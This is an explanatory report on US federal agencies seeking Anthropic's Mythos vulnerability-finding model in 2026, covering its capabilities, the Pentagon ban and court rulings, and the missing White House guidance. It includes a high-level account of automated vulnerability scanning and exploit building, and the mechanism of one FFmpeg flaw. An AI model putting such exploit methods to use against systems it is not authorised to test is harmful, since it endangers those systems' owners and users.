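# Federal agencies' requests for Anthropic's Mythos and for White House guidance on its use, June 2026

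## What Mythos does and which offices decide whether agencies may use it

In June 2026, technology chiefs at several US federal agencies complained that the White House had not told them whether they could have Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that finds security flaws in software, or how to use it if they got it. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported the complaints on June 10 in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, written for the trade publication Nextgov/FCW and based on interviews with five people who spoke anonymously. Defense One ran the story the next day as *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*. Intelligence agencies already had the model by then, even though the Trump administration had tried in February to ban Anthropic's products from the whole government.

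### What Mythos Preview can do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not train specifically to break into computers. The company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), attributes the model's skill at security work to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. The same skills can be used to repair a subtle flaw or to build an attack on it, which security researchers call an exploit. They call a flaw that the software's developers do not know about a zero-day. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), reported that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

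The improvement is clearest in a test on the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and Carlini and colleagues had it try to turn them into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

Those are the developer's own figures, but the British government's AI Security Institute also found an improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. The institute also ran the model through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person about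 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, though, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

Attackers could use the model as easily as defenders, so Anthropic kept it from the public to give defenders a head start. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and found a finished one the next morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about its ability to turn single flaws into components of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, expected rival companies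 to have comparable models within 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. As late as June 2, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody had safeguards good enough for a general release. Soon afterwards it released Mythos 5, again for vetted users, and Fable 5, a public version with added cyber safeguards.

Some people thought the alarm was overdone. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, includes their objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. If so, an agency without Mythos was missing less than its technology chief might have feared. Anthropic conceded part of the point in a May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), which said that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated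 ones.

### From scan to patch

Carlini and colleagues describe a simple method. They put a program and its source code in a container, a software environment isolated from the internet, and ask the model to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranks the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each is to hold an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles raw data from the internet might get a 5. Separate copies of the model then examine different files, starting with the highest-ranked. Each copy reads the code, looks for a possible flaw, and runs the program to test for it, repeating these steps until it writes a report with a demonstration exploit or stops without finding one. Another copy reviews the reports and discards the trivial ones. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000.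 They revealed a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely and produced several dozen other findings.

An agency needs most of its permissions before a scan starts. Anthropic has to grant access, and the agency's chief information officer (CIO), the official responsible for its computer systems, has to approve the purchase. A scan also sends the code under test to computers that the agency does not run, because participants in Anthropic's access program reach the model through the company's own service or a commercial cloud. That code may reveal a good deal about how a government system works. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which sets the general federal rules on AI, told agencies to use contracts that stop a vendor from disclosing government data, or from training its commercial products on that data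 without the agency's express permission.

Probing a live network, unlike probing a copy of some code, requires additional permission from the network's operator because it can disrupt service. Testing the OpenBSD flaw on a working firewall, for example, would take the firewall down.

After the model proposes a flaw, a person has to confirm it and judge how serious it is. One of Anthropic's examples, a flaw in the widely used video-decoding library FFmpeg, shows why. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice of a picture each block of pixels belongs to, and it marks empty entries with the number 65,535. An attacker can build a picture with so many slices that one is numbered 65,535. The decoder then treats an empty entry as a real neighboring block and writes outside its allotted memory. Mythos Preview found the flaw after automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times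 over 16 years without catching it. But Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical, since they thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Six outside security firms did most of this checking for Anthropic on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By May 22, they and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical in severity. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. An agency would need staff who can judge which findings are real and how serious they are, or money to hire them.

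The last and slowest step is the patch, which the software's owner has to write. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects by May 22, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The backlog had grown by the autumn. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws found by any of its models as of November 2 on its public disclosure dashboard. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight.

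An agency's own staff can repair code that the agency wrote, which is probably faster. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic built on its public models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributed the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code. With commercial or open-source software, the agency must tell the supplier, wait for a patch and then install it. One of the anonymous sources in the June story was referring to this work when warning that Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet".

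### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing. At the start, it named eleven participants besides itself: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; Apple; the chipmakers Broadcom and NVIDIA; the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but it did not name them.

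Participants were to use the model for defensive work on their own systems and open-source software, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

On June 2, eight days before the agencies' complaints became public, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) presented the expansion as the result of several weeks' work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Each new organization first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The expansion brought the total to about 200, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model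 Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) confirms, and made power, water, healthcare and communications much better represented than before. In October, Anthropic folded the program into a wider scheme with three tiers of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing members to the tier called Specialized Access.

None of the twelve named organizations was a government body. Anthropic was mainly looking for organizations whose code many others depend on, while a typical federal department uses a lot of software written by others. An agency that runs Microsoft and Cisco products is safer if those companies use Mythos to find flaws in the products and the agency installs the patches, but it gets no such help with the systems it built for itself.

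### Who decides in the federal government

*Federal Cybersecurity* (Jaikaran, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide for Congress, describes two relevant statutes from 2014. One makes the head of each agency ultimately responsible for the security of its systems, and the other requires the agency's CIO to review and approve its technology purchases. Formally, then, a CIO can approve a scanning tool, subject to rules set above the agency level.

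Many of those rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending. Agencies must follow OMB's memoranda on information security, which it can enforce by directing how agencies spend their money. The federal CIO, who leads technology policy across the agencies, sits in OMB. According to Jaikaran, this title does not exist in law, and its holder is formally the director of an office for electronic government. Greg Barbaccia held the post in June 2026. A month later, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*, reported that he would leave. OMB's standing guidance on AI was the memorandum from its director, Vought, which encourages quick adoption. It requires each agency to name a chief AI officer and says agency heads should let officials below them accept the risks of a given use. But it dates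 from April 2025, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and gives only general rules for adopting AI.

Most of the June complaints were about the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which is also in the White House. Its director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and leads its coordination across departments, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director*. Jaikaran adds that the director reviews agencies' budget proposals and works with agency heads to streamline security guidelines. Neither description includes a power to approve or refuse an agency's choice of software. Yet one of the sources in the June story accused ONCD of largely preventing technology leaders from making decisions about AI models. If the accusation is accurate, the office was exercising a veto based more on its position in the White House than on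 any stated authority.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, handles day-to-day defense of civilian networks. It gives agencies security tools and issues binding operational directives, which they must follow unless they obtain a waiver. A 2019 directive, for instance, already gives agencies 30 days to fix flaws that the department finds in their internet-facing systems.

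The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, oversees the security of national security systems, the classified, military and intelligence networks outside CISA's authority. Some civilian agencies also run such systems, and the NSA shares oversight of those with OMB. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 confirmed the NSA's director as "National Manager" for national security systems, with power to issue emergency directives, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. Axios' *Scoop* reported in April that the NSA was already among the unnamed organizations with access to Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

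In a June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump directed CISA to help agencies get access to the most cyber-capable AI models "where appropriate". He directed the NSA's director to decide which models belonged in that class.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before and after release under agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes it as the industry's main point of contact in the government and says it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Its agreement with Anthropic dates from 2024 and was still in force under revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests,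 but this is much more limited than letting a department scan its own networks. Commerce also formally placed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export control on June 12. CAISI played only a peripheral part in that decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Jaikaran had noted a weakness in this arrangement five years earlier. When Congress created the cybersecurity posts, it generally told their holders to coordinate with other officials without specifying how. A CIO with a question about Mythos could reasonably have taken it to OMB, ONCD or CISA, and no statute that Jaikaran describes specified which office had to answer.

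## The attempt to ban Anthropic products and the court rulings, February to April 2026

When agency technology chiefs began asking about Mythos in the spring of 2026, the president had already ordered them to stop using Anthropic's products. The order arose from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over Claude, the company's main family of models. By mid-April, one federal court had blocked most of the government's measures against Anthropic, but another had let the Pentagon's own ban continue.

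### The contract dispute

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using a dedicated version called Claude Gov. Its terms of use were looser than the commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon raised no security concerns about Anthropic under those terms, according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon also gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

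That fall the two sides began negotiating over a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It thought that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably, and that the consequences of a mistake were too grave to risk. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a promise to follow the law would not protect Americans very well. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about people than the user intended.

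The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say in military decisions. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that Pentagon officials also considered Anthropic's two exceptions too vague to work with. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled much of the negotiation, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. The court read this as an offer to relax the rules rather than a demand for a role in operations, but a military planner would understandably dislike the arrangement.

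On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first option would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

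### What the government ordered

The government took four measures in five days, on different legal authority and with different reach.

| Measure | Author and date | Legal basis | What it prohibited | Status after April 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post on Truth Social | President Trump, February 27 | None cited | All use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users | Blocked at 17 agencies |
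| Post on X | Hegseth, February 27 | None cited | Any commercial activity with Anthropic by companies that do business with the military | Blocked |
| First supply-chain-risk designation | Hegseth, March 3 | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Blocked |
| Second supply-chain-risk designation | Hegseth, March 3 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Supplying goods or services to the Pentagon, directly or as a subcontractor | In force |

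Congress wrote section 3252 to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and the Pentagon's instructions describe the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. The government had never before applied the label to an American company. Section 4713 belongs to a separate law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and Anthropic had to challenge it in a different court.

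Both designations concerned the Pentagon's own purchasing. Civilian agencies therefore had only the president's post to guide them, and it contained no instructions for carrying out the ban.

OMB would normally turn such an order into instructions, but most of the evidence suggests that it issued no formal directive. The judge in the California case found no evidence in the record that the Executive Office of the President, which includes OMB, had acted on the president's post, and Anthropic later conceded the point. The law firm Wiley wrote in April, in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, that the government had issued no government-wide instructions to implement the post. In late April, Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* referred to an OMB directive against using Anthropic in the government. OMB may have told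 agencies something informally, but Axios was probably referring to the president's post.

Three months before the complaints about Mythos, some agencies were already waiting for the White House to explain its policy on Anthropic. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reported in March that the Department of Health and Human Services had disabled Claude and then told staff that it was still waiting for more detailed federal guidance. The department asked the technology chiefs of its divisions to identify alternatives but not to switch to them yet. The Department of Veterans Affairs also suspended access until it received further guidance.

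### How the Treasury complied

On Monday, March 2, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on X that his department was ending all use of Anthropic products, including Claude (Salcedo, 2026, *Anthropic Loses All US Treasury Contracts, Bessent Says*). By the end of the week, the models were no longer available on the department's systems.

The Treasury mainly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and about 100 engineers used Anthropic's products for coding. A spokesman told FedScoop that the engineers had moved easily to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and were testing xAI's Grok. The department later asked for access to Mythos.

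Other agencies acted just as quickly. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide contracts, removed Anthropic from its purchasing schedule and from USAi.gov, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models. This affected agencies that had made no decision of their own. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury, had unlawfully issued final orders to stop using Anthropic. It found that five others, including Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs, had taken steps to comply, but found insufficient evidence that they had made a final decision.

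### What the March order blocked

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, which holds until the court decides the case. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred 17 agencies, including the Treasury and the Pentagon, from carrying out the president's post or issuing any guidance to further it. It also barred the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation.

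Lin delayed the order for seven days so that the government could ask a higher court for an emergency stay. The Justice Department gave notice of an appeal on April 2 (Bloomberg, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*, 2026) but did not request the stay, and the injunction took effect.

Lin blocked different measures for different reasons. She found in her opinion, reprinted in full as *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that the president's post probably violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute, and the Fifth Amendment by excluding the company from all federal work without notice or a hearing.

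The government replied that it acted because Anthropic refused the contract terms. Government lawyers said none of the measures would have followed if the company had agreed. Lin thought this was the wrong test. The government had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms and kept quiet. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for over a year without complaint, and if it objected only to the terms, it could have stopped using Claude. Her argument is strongest against the government-wide ban, which would have kept even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website.

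It is somewhat weaker against the designation, because Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused. But Amodei had published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the press had been covering the dispute for weeks.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Lin applied the phrase to the section 3252 designation and to Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, but not to the president's post.

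She found the Pentagon's explanation implausible. It came from a memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior without the Pentagon's consent. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it on a classified system, and the government's lawyer admitted that he knew of no way for Anthropic to do so. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth had written that none were, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered such measures.

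Lin also suspected that the stated reasons were not the real ones. The records supporting the designation dated from March 2 and 3, after Hegseth had announced the result. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and said "I think we are very close here". He had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, which is hard to reconcile with wanting a deal.

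All of these were findings about what Anthropic would probably prove. Lin confirmed most of them in her final judgment on August 27.

### What the appeals court declined to block

Anthropic filed its other lawsuit, over the section 4713 designation, directly in the federal appeals court in Washington. Lawyers disagreed at first about whether Lin's injunction also covered that designation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense that her order could be read to cover it, but that some lawyers he had spoken to thought only the appeals court could suspend the designation.

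On April 8 the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation. In its *Order* (2026), a panel of three judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and compared the harm to each side without deciding whether the designation was lawful. Anthropic would probably lose money that it could never recover, but Amodei had said that the designation would not affect the vast majority of its customers. Suspending it would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier of important technology during an active conflict, which the judges found outweighed Anthropic's losses. They agreed to hear the case quickly, with arguments on May 19, and in September the court upheld the designation.

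The law firm Kilpatrick, in *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* (2026), saw a tension between the two rulings. The appeals judges trusted the Pentagon more than Lin did. They gave weight to the Pentagon's reliance on Anthropic for updates and to the bad relations between the two sides, while Lin thought neither could justify treating the company as a likely saboteur. The rulings conflicted less in practice, because Lin had also left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

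Defense One wrote in June that the White House had been "slapped down" for its attempt to ban Anthropic products. That is a fair description of the ruling on the government-wide ban, though it was preliminary and under appeal, but the Pentagon's ban survived. The article's editor wrote in a note that a judge had ruled both Hegseth's designation and Trump's post "arbitrary and capricious", but that was true only of the designation. Lin issued no injunction against the White House itself, because she had no evidence that it had done anything to carry out the ban.

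### What agencies could do in spring 2026

Civilian agencies covered by the injunction could use Anthropic's products again from early April. On April 3, GSA withdrew its February announcement and restored the company's technology to its earlier status (GSA, 2026). Axios reported later that month that Anthropic could do business with the whole government except the Pentagon while the litigation continued. Agencies could still reject Anthropic for ordinary reasons, such as price or security, but no longer to carry out the president's post.

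Departments that Anthropic had not sued, such as Labor and Interior, were in a less certain position. Those two had disclosed uses of Anthropic's technology in 2025, but neither was among the 17 agencies in the injunction. They could buy through GSA again, though they had no court order of their own to cite if someone in the administration objected.

The injunction did not directly bind OMB or ONCD either, because both are part of the Executive Office of the President. They could not help any of the 17 agencies enforce the ban, but they could still advise agencies for or against using Mythos on other grounds, or give no advice. Neither court ruling required a civilian agency to get White House approval before using an Anthropic model.

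Pentagon components had much less freedom. The section 4713 designation still barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts, and the government told Lin in April that the department would keep moving to other AI suppliers, according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). In March the Pentagon's CIO had given components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Axios reported that they could still use Claude in late April, but on the older contract terms and without the latest updates.

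The court rulings do not explain how the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, could use Mythos Preview despite the designation. Section 4713 deals with procurement, and the NSA may not have needed to buy anything. Anthropic told the California court that it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers.

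## The first requests for Mythos and the promise of guidance, April and May 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, less than a week after the injunction against the president's ban took effect. The Treasury asked for the model within days. Most of the evidence about agencies' requests comes from officials who spoke anonymously, and some coverage did not clearly distinguish between asking for Mythos, testing it and receiving an email about it.

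### Who asked and who already had it

The Treasury made the best-documented request. Bloomberg reported on April 14, citing one unnamed source, that the department's CIO, Sam Corcos, hoped to get Mythos that week so his technology team could look for vulnerabilities. Corcos had discussed the model with the Treasury's cybersecurity team the week before and told staff to prepare for threats from powerful AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, a summary of the Bloomberg story. Semafor gave the same purpose for the request but cited no source of its own. On April 16, Bloomberg specified that the Treasury wanted to find flaws in its own software, in a story that the Miami Herald ran as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*.

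On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to a meeting in Washington and urged them to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their systems. Ten days later, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were testing it while the Treasury was still trying to get access, according to *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*, another Bloomberg story, in the Miami Herald.

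The evidence that the Energy Department asked for Mythos is much weaker. It comes from one anonymous administration official, who told Axios in mid-April that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. The official gave Energy as an example, reasoning that a department worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid would want the company's tools. The official did not mention any request for Mythos.

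The claim is plausible, though, because the Energy Department already had a multi-year research partnership with Anthropic that could affect work at all 17 national laboratories. Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, which had nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

Axios also suggested that Energy and the Treasury, which help protect the electric grid and the financial system, could use Mythos to learn where companies and local governments are vulnerable. This would be a bigger job than the one Corcos had in mind, and each department would presumably need permission from the systems' owners.

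One Commerce office seems to have had the model already. Politico reported on April 14 that CAISI, the department's testing center, was testing how well Mythos could hack. Rajan (2026) noted in *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* that Reuters could not immediately confirm this. But testing new models is CAISI's job, and an unnamed Anthropic official told Bloomberg that the company had briefed CAISI's staff before the release. Rajan's headline exaggerates the agencies' defiance, since the injunction had already taken effect. None of this was a request by Commerce to scan its own networks.

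Anthropic also briefed CISA before the release, but CISA did not get the model. Two anonymous sources told Axios so in the second half of April, and CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic’s Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026) reported the same on April 28. CISA's lack of access was strange because even security teams at power plants and banks look to it for advice on which threats to deal with first.

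Neither report establishes whether CISA had asked for access. Axios could not determine whether turmoil at CISA had slowed the agency down. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and President Trump had proposed cutting its next budget by as much as $707 million. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, had just told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". CISA got access in June.

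### What the NSA was doing with Mythos

The NSA was using Mythos Preview by April 19, according to two anonymous sources cited by Axios. One said use was wider within the Defense Department, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. Axios could not establish what the NSA was using the model for, though other organizations were mostly using it to scan their own systems.

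On April 30, Bloomberg reported that the NSA was testing Mythos on Microsoft software and comparing it with the agency's other tools. The model's speed and efficiency had impressed the agency, according to *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026). Officials did not disclose which flaws Mythos had found or whether the NSA already knew about them. Those details would have been useful to civilian agencies that run the same software.

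Defense was probably not the only purpose. By June 8, Anthropic engineers were reportedly showing NSA officials how to use the model in offensive cyber operations and building custom applications for them (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*).

Intelligence agencies also tested the model on the government's secure systems. An anonymous US official told the Associated Press on June 23 that Anthropic and the agencies had run the tests through Project Glasswing, and that Mythos had found vulnerabilities within hours. The official added, in the story carried by KIRO 7, that this did not mean the model could have exploited them in that time. Many civilian CIOs wanted this kind of scan for their own networks.

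### The email of April 14

Greg Barbaccia, the federal CIO, emailed technology and cybersecurity chiefs at Cabinet departments on April 14 under the subject line "Mythos Model Access". The recipients included officials at Defense, the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State. Barbaccia wrote that the administration was working with AI companies, other industry partners and the intelligence community to put "appropriate guardrails and safeguards" in place before it considered "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He told the recipients to expect more information "in the coming weeks" and said OMB and ONCD would keep them updated.

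He did not promise that any agency would get Mythos. Nor did he give a date or explain how agencies might use it.

The published passages of the email also do not define the "modified version". The obvious change would be to make the model more likely to refuse to build attacks. That would reduce the damage if an employee misused it or an intruder got hold of it. But it could make the model worse at the work agencies wanted done, because a demonstration exploit is often the best proof that a suspected flaw is real.

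Many people nevertheless read the email as a decision to give agencies the model. iTnews made this mistake in its headline, *White House to give US agencies Anthropic Mythos access*. Bloomberg was more careful in its first story, noting that Barbaccia had not definitely committed to anything, but it also said OMB was setting up protections that "would allow" agencies to begin using Mythos. Bloomberg changed this to "could allow" in its story the next day.

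OMB corrected that impression on April 17, when a spokesperson said, "OMB is not giving access to anything to agencies," according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). The spokesperson added that there were no policy changes and no OMB policy process under way.

This is hard to reconcile with an email an OMB official sent three days earlier about the safeguards required before a release. Perhaps the spokesperson meant only that OMB was not drafting a formal policy. Or the work may have been going on elsewhere in the White House. Barbaccia gave some support to this on April 28, when he told CyberScoop that ONCD was coordinating the government's approach. Either way, a CIO who had read both statements would not have known which office was going to decide.

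The list of recipients also doesn't reliably show which agencies had asked for Mythos. Axios reported that OMB sent the email in response to agencies' queries about whether they could use the model, and Barbaccia opened by thanking everyone who had "reached out", but neither named the agencies. The Defense Department received the email too, although its own designation of Anthropic, still in force, barred the company from its contracts, and an administration official told Axios that talks with the department were making no progress. Of the six departments that Bloomberg named, only the Treasury was reported to have asked for Mythos to scan its own software.

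### What Barbaccia thought of the model

Barbaccia told CyberScoop that he knew Mythos only from evaluations and benchmark tests, and that "the jury is still out" on how it would perform against a network with human defenders and working alarms. Britain's AI Security Institute had expressed the same reservation about its own tests.

Barbaccia did see a use for Mythos in sorting through known security flaws. The government supports a public catalog of these, called CVE, which is far too long for a person to work through quickly. Mythos could do it much faster, but someone would still have to decide which flaws mattered. He gave the example of a flaw that an attacker can exploit only during a four-nanosecond window while a computer starts up. He thought agencies should first work out which of their systems most needed protecting.

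Barbaccia also said that no federal agency had deployed Mythos, nine days after Axios reported that the NSA was using it. He may have meant only civilian agencies or not counted testing as deployment. If he meant the whole government, either he or Axios' sources were wrong, and the later reports about the NSA make it more likely that he was. The CIO Council, through which civilian agencies coordinate their technology policy, was still beginning to work out what the model meant for them, and Barbaccia said that "everybody's just curious to learn a lot more."

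### The White House meeting and the draft guidance

On April 17, the day OMB denied having a policy process, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. They discussed using Mythos within the government, Anthropic's security practices, and the company's wider plans. Bessent had ended his department's use of Anthropic's products six weeks earlier, but the department's CIO was now waiting for Mythos.

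Both sides called the meeting productive, but neither announced an agreement. Axios' sources expected the next steps to focus on how departments other than the Pentagon would use the model. Before the meeting, a White House official had said that any new technology for federal use would need a period of technical evaluation, as Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*.

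Officials disagreed about how far to trust the company. One accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in the government. But David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and a frequent critic of Anthropic, thought the warnings about hacking were "more on the real side". He reasoned that a model that is better at writing code will also be better at finding bugs and combining them into an attack.

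By late April, anonymous sources told Axios, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain-risk designation and adopt new models, including Mythos. One source described the effort as a way to "save face and bring em back in". The White House invited companies from various industries to meetings that week, and some of the meetings included "table reads" of possible guidance. The text under discussion could have reversed the supposed OMB directive against using Anthropic.

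For most of the agencies in the California case, the legal obstacle was already gone, but they had no assurance that the White House would accept their use of Mythos. A CIO who remembered the president's February order had good reason to want that assurance in writing before signing anything.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, attributed the problem to making AI policy through contracts. She told Axios that the agency that negotiates a contract ends up setting policy for the whole administration (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Other agencies then ask for exceptions because they do not want to be bound by what she called the Pentagon's "failed negotiation".

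Axios reported on May 1 that the talks were in flux, that no draft was final, and that technology companies, cybersecurity companies and trade groups had been taking part. Three days later, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was still considering executive actions that would let agencies use Mythos. Officials would not discuss the drafts and repeated that any announcement would come directly from the president.

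On April 29, an administration official said the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more companies and organizations access to Mythos, as Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials feared that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve more users without affecting the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint". Security was another reason for caution, because a small group of unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

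The worry about computing power is odd given how few agencies had the model, unless the officials were thinking of the NSA or expected other agencies to get access soon.

### Anthropic's briefings for agency CIOs

Anthropic briefed the CIOs on May 7 and 8, just over three weeks after Barbaccia had promised more information. The sessions focused mainly on defending systems against attackers who use advanced AI models such as Mythos Preview, according to several unnamed sources in Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Defense One later reported that Anthropic held the briefings in the absence of guidance from ONCD or other executive branch agencies. Neither outlet named the agencies that attended or reported that Anthropic offered them the model.

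Anthropic was also briefing Congress. Politico reported that staff on at least three committees had held or requested briefings in the week after the April announcement. In mid-May, Anthropic executives briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee on the model's ability to find flaws.

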